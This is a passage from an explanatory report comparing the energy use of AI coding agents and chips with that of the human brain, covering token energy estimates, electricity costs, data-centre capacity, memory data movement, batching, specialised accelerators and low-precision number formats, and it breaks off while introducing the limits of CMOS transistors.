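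No provider publishes the energy used by each kind of token. Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, began with an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group, that a ChatGPT query with 100,000 tokens of input takes 40 watt-hours. He then divided the energy between input and output in proportion to Anthropic's prices. With his figures and Hausfather's mix of tokens, the one-hour job looks like this:

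| Kind of token | Number | Watt-hours per million | Watt-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text reread from saved results | 1,920,000 | 39 | 75 |
| New input | 72,000 | 390 | 28 |
| Output | 8,000 | 1,950 | 16 |
| Total | 2,000,000 | | 119 |

The programmer's brain uses 20 watt-hours in that hour, so the agent uses about six times as much. The largest uncertainty is how much energy rereading takes. Hausfather puts it at 1% to 25% of the energy of new input, which gives a total between 51 and 231 watt-hours, or 2.5 to 12 times the brain's. Couch calls his method napkin math, and his figure for output is 7 joules per token, more than 20 times what Chung and colleagues measured for Qwen on problems. Some of that difference is real, since leading models are probably larger and agents work with long histories, but the estimate may well be too high.

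People's actual usage gives similar totals. Hausfather's 1,138 prompts triggered more than 14,000 calls to the model and used around 170 kilowatt-hours, or about 150 watt-hours per prompt. Couch's median session used 41 watt-hours. *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (Our World in Data, 2026) cites an International Energy Agency figure of around 50 watt-hours for an agent request with reasoning, counting only the graphics chips. Bahi considers the agent figures the least certain in his collection because they rest on two people's logs.

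Human hours also don't convert to tokens at a fixed rate. Bai and colleagues compared agents' token use with professionals' estimates of how long each fault would take to fix, and found only a modest correlation. About 7% of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. In the runs that used the most tokens, the agents often viewed and edited the same files repeatedly, and those runs were no more accurate than runs that used fewer.

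The energy an agent uses is easier to measure when it runs on a small local machine, because the machine serves one user and a meter can record its power. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), attempts at power-system problems used 42 to 102 watt-hours each, at an average of 25 to 34 watts. That is close to the brain's power of about 20 watts, so the comparison depends mostly on how long the agent takes. At 30 watts, an agent uses 1.5 times the energy of an engineer's brain if it takes as long as the engineer, and 4.5 times as much if it takes three times as long.

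Smaller jobs can take very little energy. *AgentStop* (2026) tested a model running on consumer hardware on the same kind of software faults that Bai and colleagues used. It measured about 3 watt-hours per failed attempt, which is what a human brain uses in about nine minutes. Failed attempts add to the energy of a finished job, so an agent that fails twice before it succeeds uses roughly three times the energy of one run.

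The comparison may be closer on a long project. *WFDB-x* (2026) describes a 15-day project in which Claude Opus 5.5 and its sub-agents wrote versions of a software package in seven programming languages. They made 18,655 model calls and produced 10 million output tokens, which would take 19.5 kilowatt-hours by Couch's figures. If they also reread 100,000 tokens on each call, that would add 73 kilowatt-hours. A programmer's brain would use the combined 92 kilowatt-hours in a little over two years of 40-hour weeks, which is a plausible length of time for one person to write the package seven times.

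### Counting the rest of the person

A brain can't work without a body, which uses about 100 watts. Counting the whole body, a spoken word takes 30 joules and the programmer's hour takes 100 watt-hours, only slightly less than the agent's 119 watt-hours. Given the uncertainty about rereading, the agent could use anywhere from half as much energy as the programmer to a little over twice as much.

The programmer also needs a computer. Hausfather estimates that his laptop uses about 50 watts, more than twice the power of his brain. The programmer's body also uses energy outside working hours. If we divide the body's energy use for the whole week by 40 hours of work, each working hour takes 420 watt-hours, three and a half times what the agent uses.

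The brain's 20 watts is still the figure to use in the test of parity. None of the human figures helps much in planning electricity supply, because the programmer needs food whether or not an agent does the job, so the agent's 119 watt-hours are all additional demand.

### What the work costs

At 16.8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the average US household price that Bahi uses, the electricity for the one-hour job costs 2 cents. The tokens cost about $1.50 at the prices Couch lists for Claude Opus 4.5, or about 75 times as much as the electricity. Couch's own records show a similar ratio, with a typical day using 1,300 watt-hours, or 22 cents of electricity, and $15 to $20 of tokens. If we assume the programmer earns $50 an hour, the wage for the one-hour job is more than 30 times the price of its tokens.

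The price of tokens also has to cover chips, buildings, staff, training and profit. The rent on a chip covers fewer of these, but electricity is still a small part of it. Suppose a data-centre chip rents for $3 an hour and draws 1.2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling. Its electricity costs 20 cents an hour, about 7% of the rent, so doubling the price of power would add about 7% to the cost of using the chip. Ostrovsky agrees that energy costs little compared with hardware.

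Human time can be the largest cost even when the agent does the job. If the programmer spends ten minutes checking each attempt and half the attempts succeed, every success costs about $3 in tokens and $17 in wages. A more reliable agent would save far more money than a more efficient chip.

On ARC-AGI-1, Vakde's small network used about three times as much energy as a person's brain would, but it cost about a sixth of a cent per puzzle. A person who takes two minutes at $15 an hour costs 50 cents, 300 times as much. Even allowing for the network's 44% score, a correct answer from a person would cost at least 130 times as much as one from the network. Electricity is a larger share of the cost here, about a fifth if the card ran at full power, because a desktop graphics card is much cheaper than a data-centre chip.

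People can be much cheaper on less familiar problems. GPT-6 Astra's run on ARC-AGI-3 cost $26,000, which would pay a person at the same wage for more than 1,700 hours, presumably far more than they would need to play through the games. If OpenAI's model uses about as much electricity per dollar as Couch estimates Anthropic's does, the run used roughly 2 megawatt-hours, as much as a human brain uses in eleven years.

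### How many workers could a data centre run?

Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre in September 2026, at about 946 megawatts. That much power could supply 47 million human brains or 9.5 million whole human bodies.

If all of it went to agents that used 119 watt-hours for each hour of human work, the site could do the work of nearly 8 million people at a time. Uncertainty about rereading widens that to between 4 and 18 million. Agents can work day and night, so 8 million of them would do as many hours of work in a week as 33 million people with 40-hour jobs. As a rough check, the site could serve 7.6 million people who use agents as heavily as Hausfather, who averages 3 kilowatt-hours a day.

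These numbers hold only if the agents can do the work, the site does no training, and it has enough of the right chips to turn all its power into tokens at Couch's estimated efficiency. But if today's agents could do everything a programmer does, one site could power more of them than most countries have programmers, so a shortage of power is probably not what keeps machines from doing a programmer's job.

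Replacing the 40-hour weeks of the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers would take an average of about 100 gigawatts, if agents could do all their jobs at 119 watt-hours per hour of work. AI data centres had a capacity of about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Bahi calculates that if a billion people each gave an agent ten tasks a day, the agents would need about 63 gigawatts, nearly as much as all the world's data centres draw in 2026.

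### Where watts are a real limit

Inefficiency limits how long a battery-powered machine can run. *From Single-Shot QA to Continuous Perception* (2026) measured the energy used by models that interpret images on a Jetson, a small Nvidia computer board. One 256-token answer from a model with 12 billion weights took 943 joules, so a 50-watt-hour battery could supply at most 191 answers. A robot that queried the model about its surroundings every ten seconds would drain the battery in 32 minutes, even without counting the energy used by its motors. The same battery holds enough energy to run a human brain for two and a half hours.

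Phones have even less energy available. A typical phone battery holds about 15 watt-hours, enough for 57 such answers or five of the failed coding attempts in *AgentStop*. A phone or robot can send its requests to a data centre instead, but then it needs a reliable connection and has to wait for the reply. These limits are acceptable for a chatbot but much less so for a robot that has to react quickly to avoid dropping something.

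For data centres, the difficulty is getting enough power to one place quickly. Epoch AI finds that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Ostrovsky reports that waiting for grid connections has delayed AI companies, so some have built their own gas-fired generators, and xAI brought a 140-megawatt site online in 122 days this way. Training a leading model could require 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade, while the largest US power plant can generate about 7, so companies might have to split a training run between several sites.

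Data centres of all kinds use about 1.5% of the world's electricity, but they can strain local grids. Our World in Data puts their share above 20% in Ireland and above a quarter in Virginia. Grids have to be large enough for the busiest hours of the year, so they have spare capacity the rest of the time. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that the US grid could supply another 76 gigawatts if data centres partly shut down at those peaks, cutting their annual consumption by 0.25%.

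## Where does the energy go inside an AI chip?

When a language model writes for a single user, most of the chip's energy goes into moving weights and very little into arithmetic. Arithmetic takes the larger share only when the chip fetches each weight once and uses it many times. The energy used per word therefore depends heavily on how many people are using the model at once.

### The path of one weight

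An AI accelerator such as Nvidia's H100 keeps a model's weights in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor. To use a weight, the processor fetches it from HBM into a cache, copies it into a smaller memory next to the arithmetic units, and loads it into a register, which feeds the multiplier.

Karfakis, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TokenJoule*, give the energy of these steps on the A100, the H100's predecessor. For one 16-bit weight, in picojoules (trillionths of a joule), their figures come to:

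| Step | Picojoules |
|---|---|
| Reading from HBM | 210 |
| Passing through the cache | 75 |
| Passing through the memory beside the arithmetic units | 25 |
| One multiplication and one addition | 1.4 |

The team gives no separate figure for the register, but the arithmetic figure presumably includes it. Delivering a weight that the chip uses only once takes 310 picojoules, over 200 times as much energy as the arithmetic. These figures seem reliable, because when the team used them to predict the energy use of 127 runs on a single A100, the average error was about 4%.

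Discussions of this subject often cite a much larger ratio, roughly 64,000. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) repeats an estimate by the chip designer Bill Dally and his co-authors that adding two 32-bit numbers takes about 0.02 picojoules, while fetching them from memory takes about 1,300 picojoules. The ratio of about 200 is the better guide to a neural network on a real chip, because Dally's figure for addition covers only the adder. A neural network also has to multiply, and the A100's figure includes the circuits that support the arithmetic.

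Reading a memory cell takes much less energy than carrying its contents to the processor. *RPU* (2026) models the energy use of HBM3E, a recent generation of high-bandwidth memory, which reportedly uses 3.44 picojoules per bit. Opening a row of cells takes 0.18 picojoules, and the interface to the processor takes 0.25 picojoules. Nearly all the rest goes into moving data through the wires across each memory chip and the vertical links between the stacked chips.

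In *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory*, Olgun, Galanopoulos and colleagues (2026) found direct evidence of this in 36 older HBM2 chips. They changed only the pattern of ones and zeros that the chips sent. The chips drew 29% more current on average when the pattern made certain internal wires switch between one and zero.

They also measured the memory of the H200, which is an H100 with faster memory. The memory drew up to 248 watts, about 35% of the accelerator's power budget, while delivering 4.52 terabytes a second. That is 6.9 picojoules per bit, between *RPU*'s figure of 3.44 and the A100's 13.1. The figures differ partly because they cover different equipment. The A100's figure includes 8.5 picojoules for circuits on the processor side. Olgun and colleagues project that the next generation of memory, HBM4, will use at most 6% less energy per bit at its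 top speed than HBM3E.

A model that is too large for one accelerator must run on several, and sending a bit between them takes about 8 picojoules. The accelerators exchange intermediate results, which are far smaller than the weights. A typical 70-billion-weight model has 80 layers that each pass on about 8,000 numbers, so the traffic comes to a few megabytes per token. The links therefore use little energy, but the accelerators have to wait for one another twice in every layer, and they draw power while they wait.

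### How memory limits speed

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a program performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. A chip's speed on that program can't exceed the limit given by the roofline formula:

**Attainable speed = the lesser of peak speed and memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity**

The name comes from the formula's graph, which slopes upward and then runs flat. The program is waiting for memory on the slope, and the arithmetic units are fully busy on the flat part.

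Epoch AI lists the H100's peak speed as 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers and its memory bandwidth as 3.3 terabytes a second. To reach that peak, the chip has to do 600 operations for each byte it fetches from memory. At 16 bits, the peak speed is half as high, so the figure falls to 300. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives about the same figure for other data-centre accelerators. Each use of a weight takes two operations, so in both formats the chip has to use each weight about 300 times per fetch.

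Writing an answer for one user falls far short of that. A model with 70 billion weights at 8 bits takes up 70 gigabytes. The H100 has to read all the weights to produce one token, which takes 70 ÷ 3,300 seconds, or about 21 milliseconds. The 140 billion arithmetic operations would take 0.07 milliseconds at peak speed. The intensity is only two operations per byte, so the chip can't exceed a third of one percent of its peak, or about 47 tokens a second.

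Real programs rarely reach peak speed. Epoch AI estimates that training typically runs at 20% to 70% of the peak, but even at 20% the arithmetic would take only 0.35 milliseconds. Storing the weights at 16 bits would double the amount to read. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calculates that, with memory running at 2 terabytes a second, a 70-billion-weight model at that precision takes 70 milliseconds to read and half a millisecond to compute.

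The chip can't keep the weights after the first token because they don't fit in its on-chip memory. According to Olin-Ammentorp, the H100 has 34 megabytes of registers and 50 megabytes of cache, together enough to hold about 0.1% of the model. This memory is fast, but it needs six transistors per bit and takes up a lot of space. By the time the processor reaches the model's last layer, it has overwritten the weights of the first, so it must fetch them again for the next token. Some companies avoid this by building chips with far more on-chip memory, though a large model then needs many chips.

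Chips' computing speed has grown faster than their memory capacity and bandwidth, a trend engineers call the memory wall. In Epoch AI's data on chips from 2010 to 2023, computing speed doubled every 2.3 years, while memory capacity and bandwidth doubled about every four. At those rates, the arithmetic intensity (operations per byte moved from memory) needed to keep a chip busy doubles roughly every five years.

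### Time and energy are different limits

The roofline predicts how long a program takes, but not how much energy it uses. A chip can fetch data while it calculates, so the fetching may add no time, but it still takes energy. Karfakis and colleagues found that A100 runs taking nearly the same time could differ in energy use by a factor of 6.6.

Multiplying large matrices is close to the best case, because the chip can reuse every number it reads. In *Joule is FLOP*, Liu, Mo and colleagues (2026) measured the energy used to multiply two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices on Nvidia's B200. Each input number takes part in 8,192 multiplications. Moving data took 17.9% of the energy. Most of that went into moving numbers within the processor, and reading from HBM took only 3.8% of the total.

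Saving that energy also saved time. On work like this, the B200 reaches its power limit of about 1,000 watts and slows its clock to stay within it, so a program that needs less energy can run at a higher clock speed. Liu and colleagues wrote a program that moved less data. It needed 0.6% more clock cycles than the best version in Nvidia's library, but used 5.6% less energy and finished about 5% faster.

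### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

A language model reads a prompt much more efficiently than it writes an answer. The whole prompt is available at the start, so the chip can fetch a layer's weights once and apply them to every token. With a 1,000-token prompt, the 70-billion-weight model performs about 2,000 operations per byte of weights, well above the 600 that the H100 needs. At peak speed, the chip would read the prompt in 71 milliseconds.

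Writing 1,000 tokens for one user takes at least 21 seconds, because each new token depends on the one before. The chip has to go through all the weights before it can start on the next token. Reading 1,000 tokens involves about the same amount of arithmetic, but writing them takes 300 times as long.

*A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) found that, on one A100, each additional output token took about 1.72 joules, while reading the prompt used a negligible share of the energy. That share may not be negligible for coding agents, which read far more than they write.

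### Sharing the weights among users

Batching makes writing text more like reading it, because the chip uses a layer's weights for every request in the batch before moving on to the next layer.

Suppose each step takes *k* joules however many requests there are, mainly to read the weights. Each request adds *m* joules for its own arithmetic and data. A step with *b* requests then takes *k* + *mb* joules and produces *b* tokens, so the energy per token is:

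**E(b) = m + k/b**

For the 70-billion-weight model, reading 70 gigabytes of weights at the H200's 6.9 picojoules per bit takes 3.9 joules. The arithmetic for each token takes 0.1 joules at the A100's 0.7 picojoules per operation. Users served together share the energy of reading the weights, but each request needs its own arithmetic. A token therefore takes 4 joules with one user, about 0.5 with ten and 0.14 with a hundred. Going from a hundred users to a thousand saves only another quarter, because most of the remaining energy goes to arithmetic.

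By this estimate, a two-token word takes 8 joules with one user, more than the 6 joules a speaker's brain uses per word, but 0.28 joules with a hundred users. So batching is the main reason Qwen 3 32B used so little energy per word on a B200. Even with large batches, arithmetic may have used less than half of the energy. At 0.7 picojoules per operation, it would account for 0.045 of Qwen's 0.15 joules per token. The rest presumably went into the caches, the chip's background power and reading the results the model saves for each conversation, which requests can't share.

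Very small batches waste arithmetic too. The A100's matrix units work on blocks of a fixed size, so the chip fills any empty places with zeros and multiplies those as well. Karfakis and colleagues tested an 8-billion-weight model and found that, with the smallest batches, the chip performed up to 64 times as many operations as it needed. The padding took up to a fifth of the energy the chip used above its idle level.

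Olin-Ammentorp plotted the energy of 12 models on the H100 and B200 against batch size. The energy per token falls steeply at first as the batch grows. Beyond a point that varies by model, larger batches no longer save energy but still make users wait longer for each token.

The roofline explains part of that wait. With fewer than about 300 requests, the H100 takes the same 21 milliseconds to read the weights at each step, so another user adds little delay. With 1,000 requests, the arithmetic alone takes 71 milliseconds, and each user gets at most 14 tokens a second. In practice, the delay starts growing at fewer requests, because the chip also has to read every conversation's saved results. Those results also take up memory, and the 70-billion-weight model leaves only 10 of the H100's 80 gigabytes free.

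Memory that uses more energy per bit can use less per answer if it has room for larger batches. Karfakis and colleagues modelled a 235-billion-weight version of Qwen 3 on accelerators with either HBM or GDDR7, the memory found in graphics cards. Both had the same bandwidth, but the GDDR7 version had 128 gigabytes instead of 40 and used 1.4 times as much energy per bit. When each user needed more than 20 tokens a second, batches had to be small, and HBM produced 12% to 15% more tokens per joule. At slower speeds, GDDR7 could hold larger batches and produced up to 2.3 times as many tokens per joule.

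The same team modelled the effect of doubling an accelerator's memory capacity, bandwidth or computing speed. No upgrade saved more than 6% of the energy if the software kept its old settings. With new settings, including larger batches, the savings reached 31%.

### The brain serves one user

A brain's synapses apply their weights where they store them, so the brain doesn't need to spread its energy use over many users, and it couldn't. It responds without waiting for other requests to arrive.

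The brain also appears to store far more than an accelerator. Olin-Ammentorp estimates its capacity at 59 to 590 terabytes by multiplying 10^14 to 10^15 synapses by 4.7 bits each, enough to distinguish 26 synaptic strengths. The largest memory among the 170 accelerators he surveyed is 288 gigabytes, which is 200 to 2,000 times less.

That comparison depends on how much a synapse stores, and 4.7 bits is near the top of the range of estimates Carlsmith reports. At one bit per synapse, the total would be 12.5 to 125 terabytes, still more than 40 times the largest accelerator's memory. About 200 of those accelerators could together hold 59 terabytes, so the capacity problem alone can be overcome.

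Using all those weights for one user would be much harder. Reading 59 terabytes once, at 6.9 picojoules per bit, would take about 3,300 joules, as much as a brain uses in nearly three minutes. A machine that did this for every token would be very inefficient, however little energy its arithmetic used. To avoid this, it would have to read only a small part of its weights for each token, or do the arithmetic inside the memory.

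Like the brain, robots and other devices that run their own models usually serve one user. The 12-billion-weight model that ran on a Jetson board used about 3.7 joules per token, including the energy to interpret the image. That is roughly 25 times as much as Qwen 3 32B used on a shared B200, although Qwen has more than twice as many weights.

### Idle chips, cooling and power conversion

Chips also draw power while they wait. Assuming an H100 draws 100 watts regardless of what it is doing, this adds 2.1 joules to each 21-millisecond step, which is 20 times the energy of one user's arithmetic. This energy belongs in *k* because everyone in the batch shares it. When there are no requests, the chip still draws this power without producing anything.

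Energy is also lost on the way to the chip. The grid delivers alternating current at high voltage, while the processor runs on direct current at about one volt. Every conversion between them turns some electricity into heat, and the cooling system uses more electricity to remove both that heat and the chip's. Data-centre operators measure this overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the power used by the whole site divided by the power that reaches its computing equipment.

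A low PUE doesn't mean that a site runs AI efficiently, since a hall full of idle chips could have one too. *MLPerf Power* (Tschand, Rajan and colleagues, 2024) lists using PUE to judge AI efficiency as a common measurement mistake. Another is measuring only the accelerators, which leaves out the energy that ordinary processors use to load data and networks use to carry results. Cooling is also hard to compare, because an air-cooled server's measured power includes its fans, while much of the cooling for a liquid-cooled server happens elsewhere in the building. Rated power is a poor substitute for measurement because it is often far above what a machine uses.

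Epoch AI estimates that accelerators account for about 40% of a data centre's power. If so, the site uses about 2.5 joules for every joule the accelerators use. With idle power included, the 70-billion-weight model would then need about 30 joules per word when serving a single user, roughly what a speaker's whole body uses per word. When serving a hundred users, it would need about 0.8 joules per word.

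## How much have specialised chips gained, and how much is left?

Between 2017 and 2024, the peak operations per joule of Nvidia's leading AI chip rose 5.5-fold, comparing the same number format on the same kind of circuit. The gain was 170-fold if the comparison includes the switch from 32-bit to 4-bit numbers and from general-purpose circuits to ones made for matrices. Conventional transistors may have room for another hundredfold gain, which would take roughly 15 years at recent rates.

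### How specialisation saves energy

An ordinary processor can run any program, and that flexibility uses energy. For each addition it must fetch an instruction, decode it, find the two numbers and store the result, and these steps together use far more energy than the addition itself. A neural network needs little of this flexibility, because it repeats the same multiplications and additions billions of times in a predictable order.

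A graphics processing unit (GPU) applies one instruction to many numbers at once. Nvidia's GPUs since the V100 also have matrix units, which multiply blocks of numbers. Multiplying two 16 × 16 matrices takes 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions, so a single instruction that does it all spreads its overhead over about 8,000 operations. The unit can also read each of the 512 input numbers once and use it in 16 multiplications.

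Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) takes this reuse further with a systolic array, a grid of multipliers that pass numbers to their neighbours. Each multiplier holds one weight. Inputs enter at the left edge and move one place to the right every clock tick. Running totals move down the columns, and each multiplier adds its product to the total before passing it on. In a 128 by 128 grid, only 128 new inputs per tick keep all 16,384 multipliers busy, and the numbers travel along very short wires.

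However, the grid has a fixed shape, so a 100 × 100 block of weights fills only 61% of it and the rest of the multipliers do nothing useful. Programs that branch often or read data from unpredictable places in memory fit neither the grid nor a GPU's matrix units, so an ordinary processor still has to run them.

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, give a rough idea of how much overhead remains. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it completes in a clock cycle. If a third of them serve that format, which is a guess, each operation uses about 49,000 transistors, while a bare 16-bit multiplier needs around 4,800. Removing all the overhead would therefore cut the number of transistors per 16-bit operation about tenfold.

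### Chips that keep the weights close

Some companies have instead tried to reduce data movement. Cerebras makes a single processor from an entire silicon wafer, the disc that manufacturers normally cut into many chips, and fills much of it with fast memory. Groq's chip has no external memory. Its compiler, the software that translates a program into machine instructions, fixes the timing of every step in advance, so the chip needs less circuitry for managing delays.

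*The xPU-athalon* (Golden, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared these designs with chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Intel's Gaudi line and SambaNova. Going by peak speed and rated power, Cerebras's CS-3 needs 54% as much power as H100s that do the same number of operations per second, and AMD's MI300, a GPU, needs 81% as much. The CS-3's radically different design therefore saves less than half the energy of arithmetic, and Nvidia's next GPU, the B200, nearly caught up with it. At about 1,000 watts, the B200 needs around 64% as much power as the H100 for the same 16-bit work.

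The wafer has a clearer advantage in communication, because more of the data stays on one piece of silicon. But Golden and colleagues also found that the Cerebras, SambaNova and Gaudi machines drew 10% to 60% more power than GPUs when idle, so a lightly used machine could lose much of its energy savings.

Groq's results depend even more on scale. On single operations, its chip was up to 300 times faster than an H100. But holding a 70-billion-weight model takes from 2 to 576 accelerators, depending on the platform, and a chip that relies entirely on its own small memory is at a great disadvantage. In the team's theoretical comparison, Groq was among the best platforms for writing text only if communication between chips took no extra time. Groq's chip also needs about nine times as much silicon as an H100 for the same peak speed.

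These designs are also harder to program. Golden and colleagues report that compiling a model for the newer kinds of accelerator could take up to 5,000 times as long as for a GPU. They could run the 70-billion-weight model directly on the GPUs, Gaudi and the TPU, but for Cerebras, SambaNova and Groq they had to use online services, which hide most of what the hardware is doing. Horowitz (2014) made an early argument for building hardware around particular applications, but warned that engineers would need better design tools first.

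The comparison includes the first generation of Gaudi and the TPU v5e from 2023, for which the team had no power measurements, and leaves out Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so its ranking may be out of date. Google may also be putting more memory on its chips, but the evidence is weak. The blog of Pinggy, a software vendor, lists "3x SRAM" (fast on-chip memory) among the strengths of the TPU 8i.

The most specialised chip possible would have one model's weights built permanently into its circuits. It would never have to fetch a weight, but it could not run a better model when one came out. That is a serious drawback because chips often stay in use longer than models. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* reports that developers were still publishing frontier models trained on a typical leading chip 3.9 years after its release.

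### Fewer bits per number

A floating-point number has one bit for its sign, several for an exponent that sets its scale, and the rest for its digits. A 32-bit number is accurate to about seven decimal digits and a 16-bit one to about three. A common 4-bit format can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives.

Storing or moving a number takes energy roughly in proportion to its length in bits. Using fewer bits can save even more energy in multiplication, because a simple multiplier combines every digit of one number with every digit of the other, as in long multiplication. Ho and colleagues estimate that a 4-bit multiplier needs about 300 transistors, a sixteenth as many as a 16-bit one. Real chips gain less, because they also have to move the numbers and control the work. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that halving the bits doubles a chip's speed.

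*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers mainly trained networks with 32-bit numbers until the 2010s, moved to 16 bits late in that decade and have since begun moving to 8. Chip makers added circuits for the smaller formats over the same period, so it is easy to mistake gains from better circuits for gains from using fewer bits.

The H100's peak speeds help show how much of the gain comes from matrix units and how much from using fewer bits per number. In Epoch AI's data, the chip does 67 trillion 32-bit operations a second on its ordinary circuits and 495 trillion 19-bit operations a second on its matrix units. Speed rises more than sevenfold while the number of bits falls by only 40%, so most of this gain must come from the matrix units. Going from 19 bits to 16 and then to 8 doubles the speed each time, to 1,980 trillion operations a second.

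The same approach works for energy. The table uses peak speeds from Epoch AI, the 4-bit speed listed for the B200 in SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, and assumed power draws of 300 watts for the V100 and 1,000 watts for the B200.

| Chip and format | Trillion operations per joule | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017), 32 bits, ordinary circuits | 0.05 | |
| V100, 16 bits, matrix units | 0.4 | 7.5 times |
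| B200 (2024), 16 bits, matrix units | 2.2 | 5.5 times |
| B200, 4 bits, matrix units | 9 | 4 times |

If each halving of the bits doubles the number of operations per joule, going from 32 bits to 4 accounts for a factor of 8. Matrix units then account for a factor of nearly 4, and everything else that changed between the two chips for 5.5. Together, the three gains multiply to about 170. Comparing one chip's 4-bit speed with another's 8-bit speed also makes the first look twice as good, because it uses half the bits.

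### What low precision costs

A 4-bit format has too few values to represent a network's weights well on its own. Suppose the largest weight in a layer is 3. Dividing every weight by 0.5 makes the largest one 6, the top of the 4-bit range, but weights as small as 0.012 become 0.024 or less and round to zero.

Block scaling avoids this by giving each small group of weights its own scale. If the largest weight in a block is 0.03, a scale of 0.005 maps it to 6. The weight of 0.012 becomes 2.4, which rounds to 2 and represents 0.010. This is still inexact but much closer than zero. An unusually large weight now reduces accuracy only within its own block. One 8-bit scale for every 32 weights adds a quarter of a bit per weight, and one for every 16 adds half a bit.

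Training usually needs more precision than inference because it makes many tiny adjustments. In a common 8-bit format, the next number above 1 is 1.125. If a training step raises a weight from 1 to 1.001, the result rounds back to 1 and the adjustment is lost. Developers can avoid this by keeping a more precise copy of the weights while doing most of the arithmetic in a small format, but this gives up part of the saving.

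BitNet, a design from Microsoft researchers, goes much further and allows each weight to be only −1, 0 or 1, which takes about 1.58 bits per weight. A weight of 1 means adding the input, −1 means subtracting it and 0 means skipping it, so the chip doesn't have to multiply by the weights. The network has to be trained with this restriction, because rounding the weights of a finished network so coarsely would usually ruin it. Chips without circuits for three-valued weights miss much of the saving in arithmetic, but they still have less to read from memory.

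How much this saves depends on the number of users. In the earlier example of a 70-billion-weight model with 8-bit weights, reading the weights took 3.9 joules and the arithmetic for each token took 0.1. Storing the weights in 1.58 bits cuts the reading to about 0.8 joules. If the arithmetic takes as much energy as before, the total per token falls from 4 joules to 0.9 with one user, but only from 0.14 to 0.11 with a hundred. Very small weights are therefore most valuable in phones and robots, which can't share the energy of reading them among many users.

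These savings assume that the model works as well as before. Rounding tends to do more damage when a model of a given size has learned from more text, because each weight has to store more information. Larger models usually lose less from rounding because they can spread what they have learned over more weights. Small models that companies train on very large amounts of text to make them cheap to run may therefore be the hardest to round without making them work worse.

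If halving the bits per weight means a developer has to double the number of weights, the model takes up as much memory as before and needs twice as many operations per token. By the rule of thumb, each operation uses half as much energy, so the energy per token doesn't change.

Precision also can't be cut much further. Epoch AI thinks developers had taken most of the easy gains by 2025. Going from 4 bits to 1 would be two more halvings, or a factor of about four. Four bits is already close to the 4.7 that Olin-Ammentorp assumes a synapse can store, so the brain's remaining advantages probably don't come from using coarser numbers.

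### How fast efficiency has risen

Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) finds that operations per joule on leading chips have doubled every two years. Epoch AI's later overview of AI chips repeats the 40% but gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which implies growth of only about 29% a year. At 40% a year, efficiency would double in 2.1 years. Efficiency at 16 bits also grew 29% a year from the V100 to the B200, so 40% may be too high for Nvidia's main line of chips.

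Pilz and colleagues find that the energy efficiency of whole AI supercomputers improved by a factor of 1.34 a year between 2019 and 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.25 to 1.43. They divided peak 16-bit speed by the site's peak power, including cooling, for systems that were among the ten fastest when they began operating. They had to estimate the power of most systems from the number and type of chips.

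Almost all of this gain came from better chips. At 1.34 times a year, efficiency rises nearly sixfold in six years. In the team's figures, power usage effectiveness (PUE) fell from 1.22 to 1.10 over the same period, which saved only about 10% of the energy. Eliminating the remaining losses from cooling and power conversion would save only about another 9%.

| Yearly gain in operations per joule | Years to a 10-fold gain | Years to a 100-fold gain |
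|---|---|---|
| 40% (leading chips) | 6.8 | 13.7 |
| 34% (whole supercomputers) | 7.9 | 15.7 |
| 29% (V100 to B200, 16 bits) | 9.1 | 18.2 |

At these rates, hardware alone could close some of the gaps described earlier. The agent that used six times as much energy as a programmer's brain would match the brain's energy use in five to seven years, if it still processed the same number of tokens and real efficiency improved as fast as peak efficiency.

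The memory wall could prevent the second condition from holding, but the gap between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth hasn't widened in the latest chips. From the H100 to the B200, 16-bit arithmetic speed rose by a factor of 2.2, while bandwidth rose by a factor of 2.4, from 3.35 to 8 terabytes a second. If the B200 stores weights in 4 bits and the H100 stores them in 8, the B200 can read nearly five times as many weights per second.

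Peak speed now understates progress, perhaps because memory has improved. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year, while its capacity to run agents, an index that also counts memory and communication between chips, grew 4.6 times. Both figures measure total capacity, so they reflect purchases of more chips as well as better ones, and neither measures energy.

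Most published figures for new chips are manufacturers' claims. Epoch AI's database of over 180 accelerators takes its speeds from manufacturers' datasheets, and the 9,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second that SemiAnalysis lists for the B200 is also a peak specification. SemiAnalysis runs its own daily tests of language models on Nvidia's and AMD's chips, which are a better guide to what buyers get. Google's newest chips are harder to judge. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s. The average TPU shipped therefore had the computing power of 2.5 H100s, but calculating its efficiency would also require its power consumption.

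Chips can run far below their peak efficiency. A B200 running Qwen 3 32B performed about 0.4 trillion operations per joule, while its peak is 2.2 trillion at 16 bits and 9 trillion at 4 bits. Better software could close some of that gap without a new chip.

So far, companies have used more efficient chips to do more computing rather than to use less electricity. Pilz and colleagues find that each year the speed of leading AI supercomputers grew by a factor of 2.5 and their power needs doubled.

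### The ceiling for conventional transistors

Nearly all of today's chips use a technology called CMOS (complementary metal-oxide semiconductor). Ho and colleagues estimate the most operations per joule that it could ever achieve by adding the energy needed to switch transistors to the energy needed to charge the wires between them:

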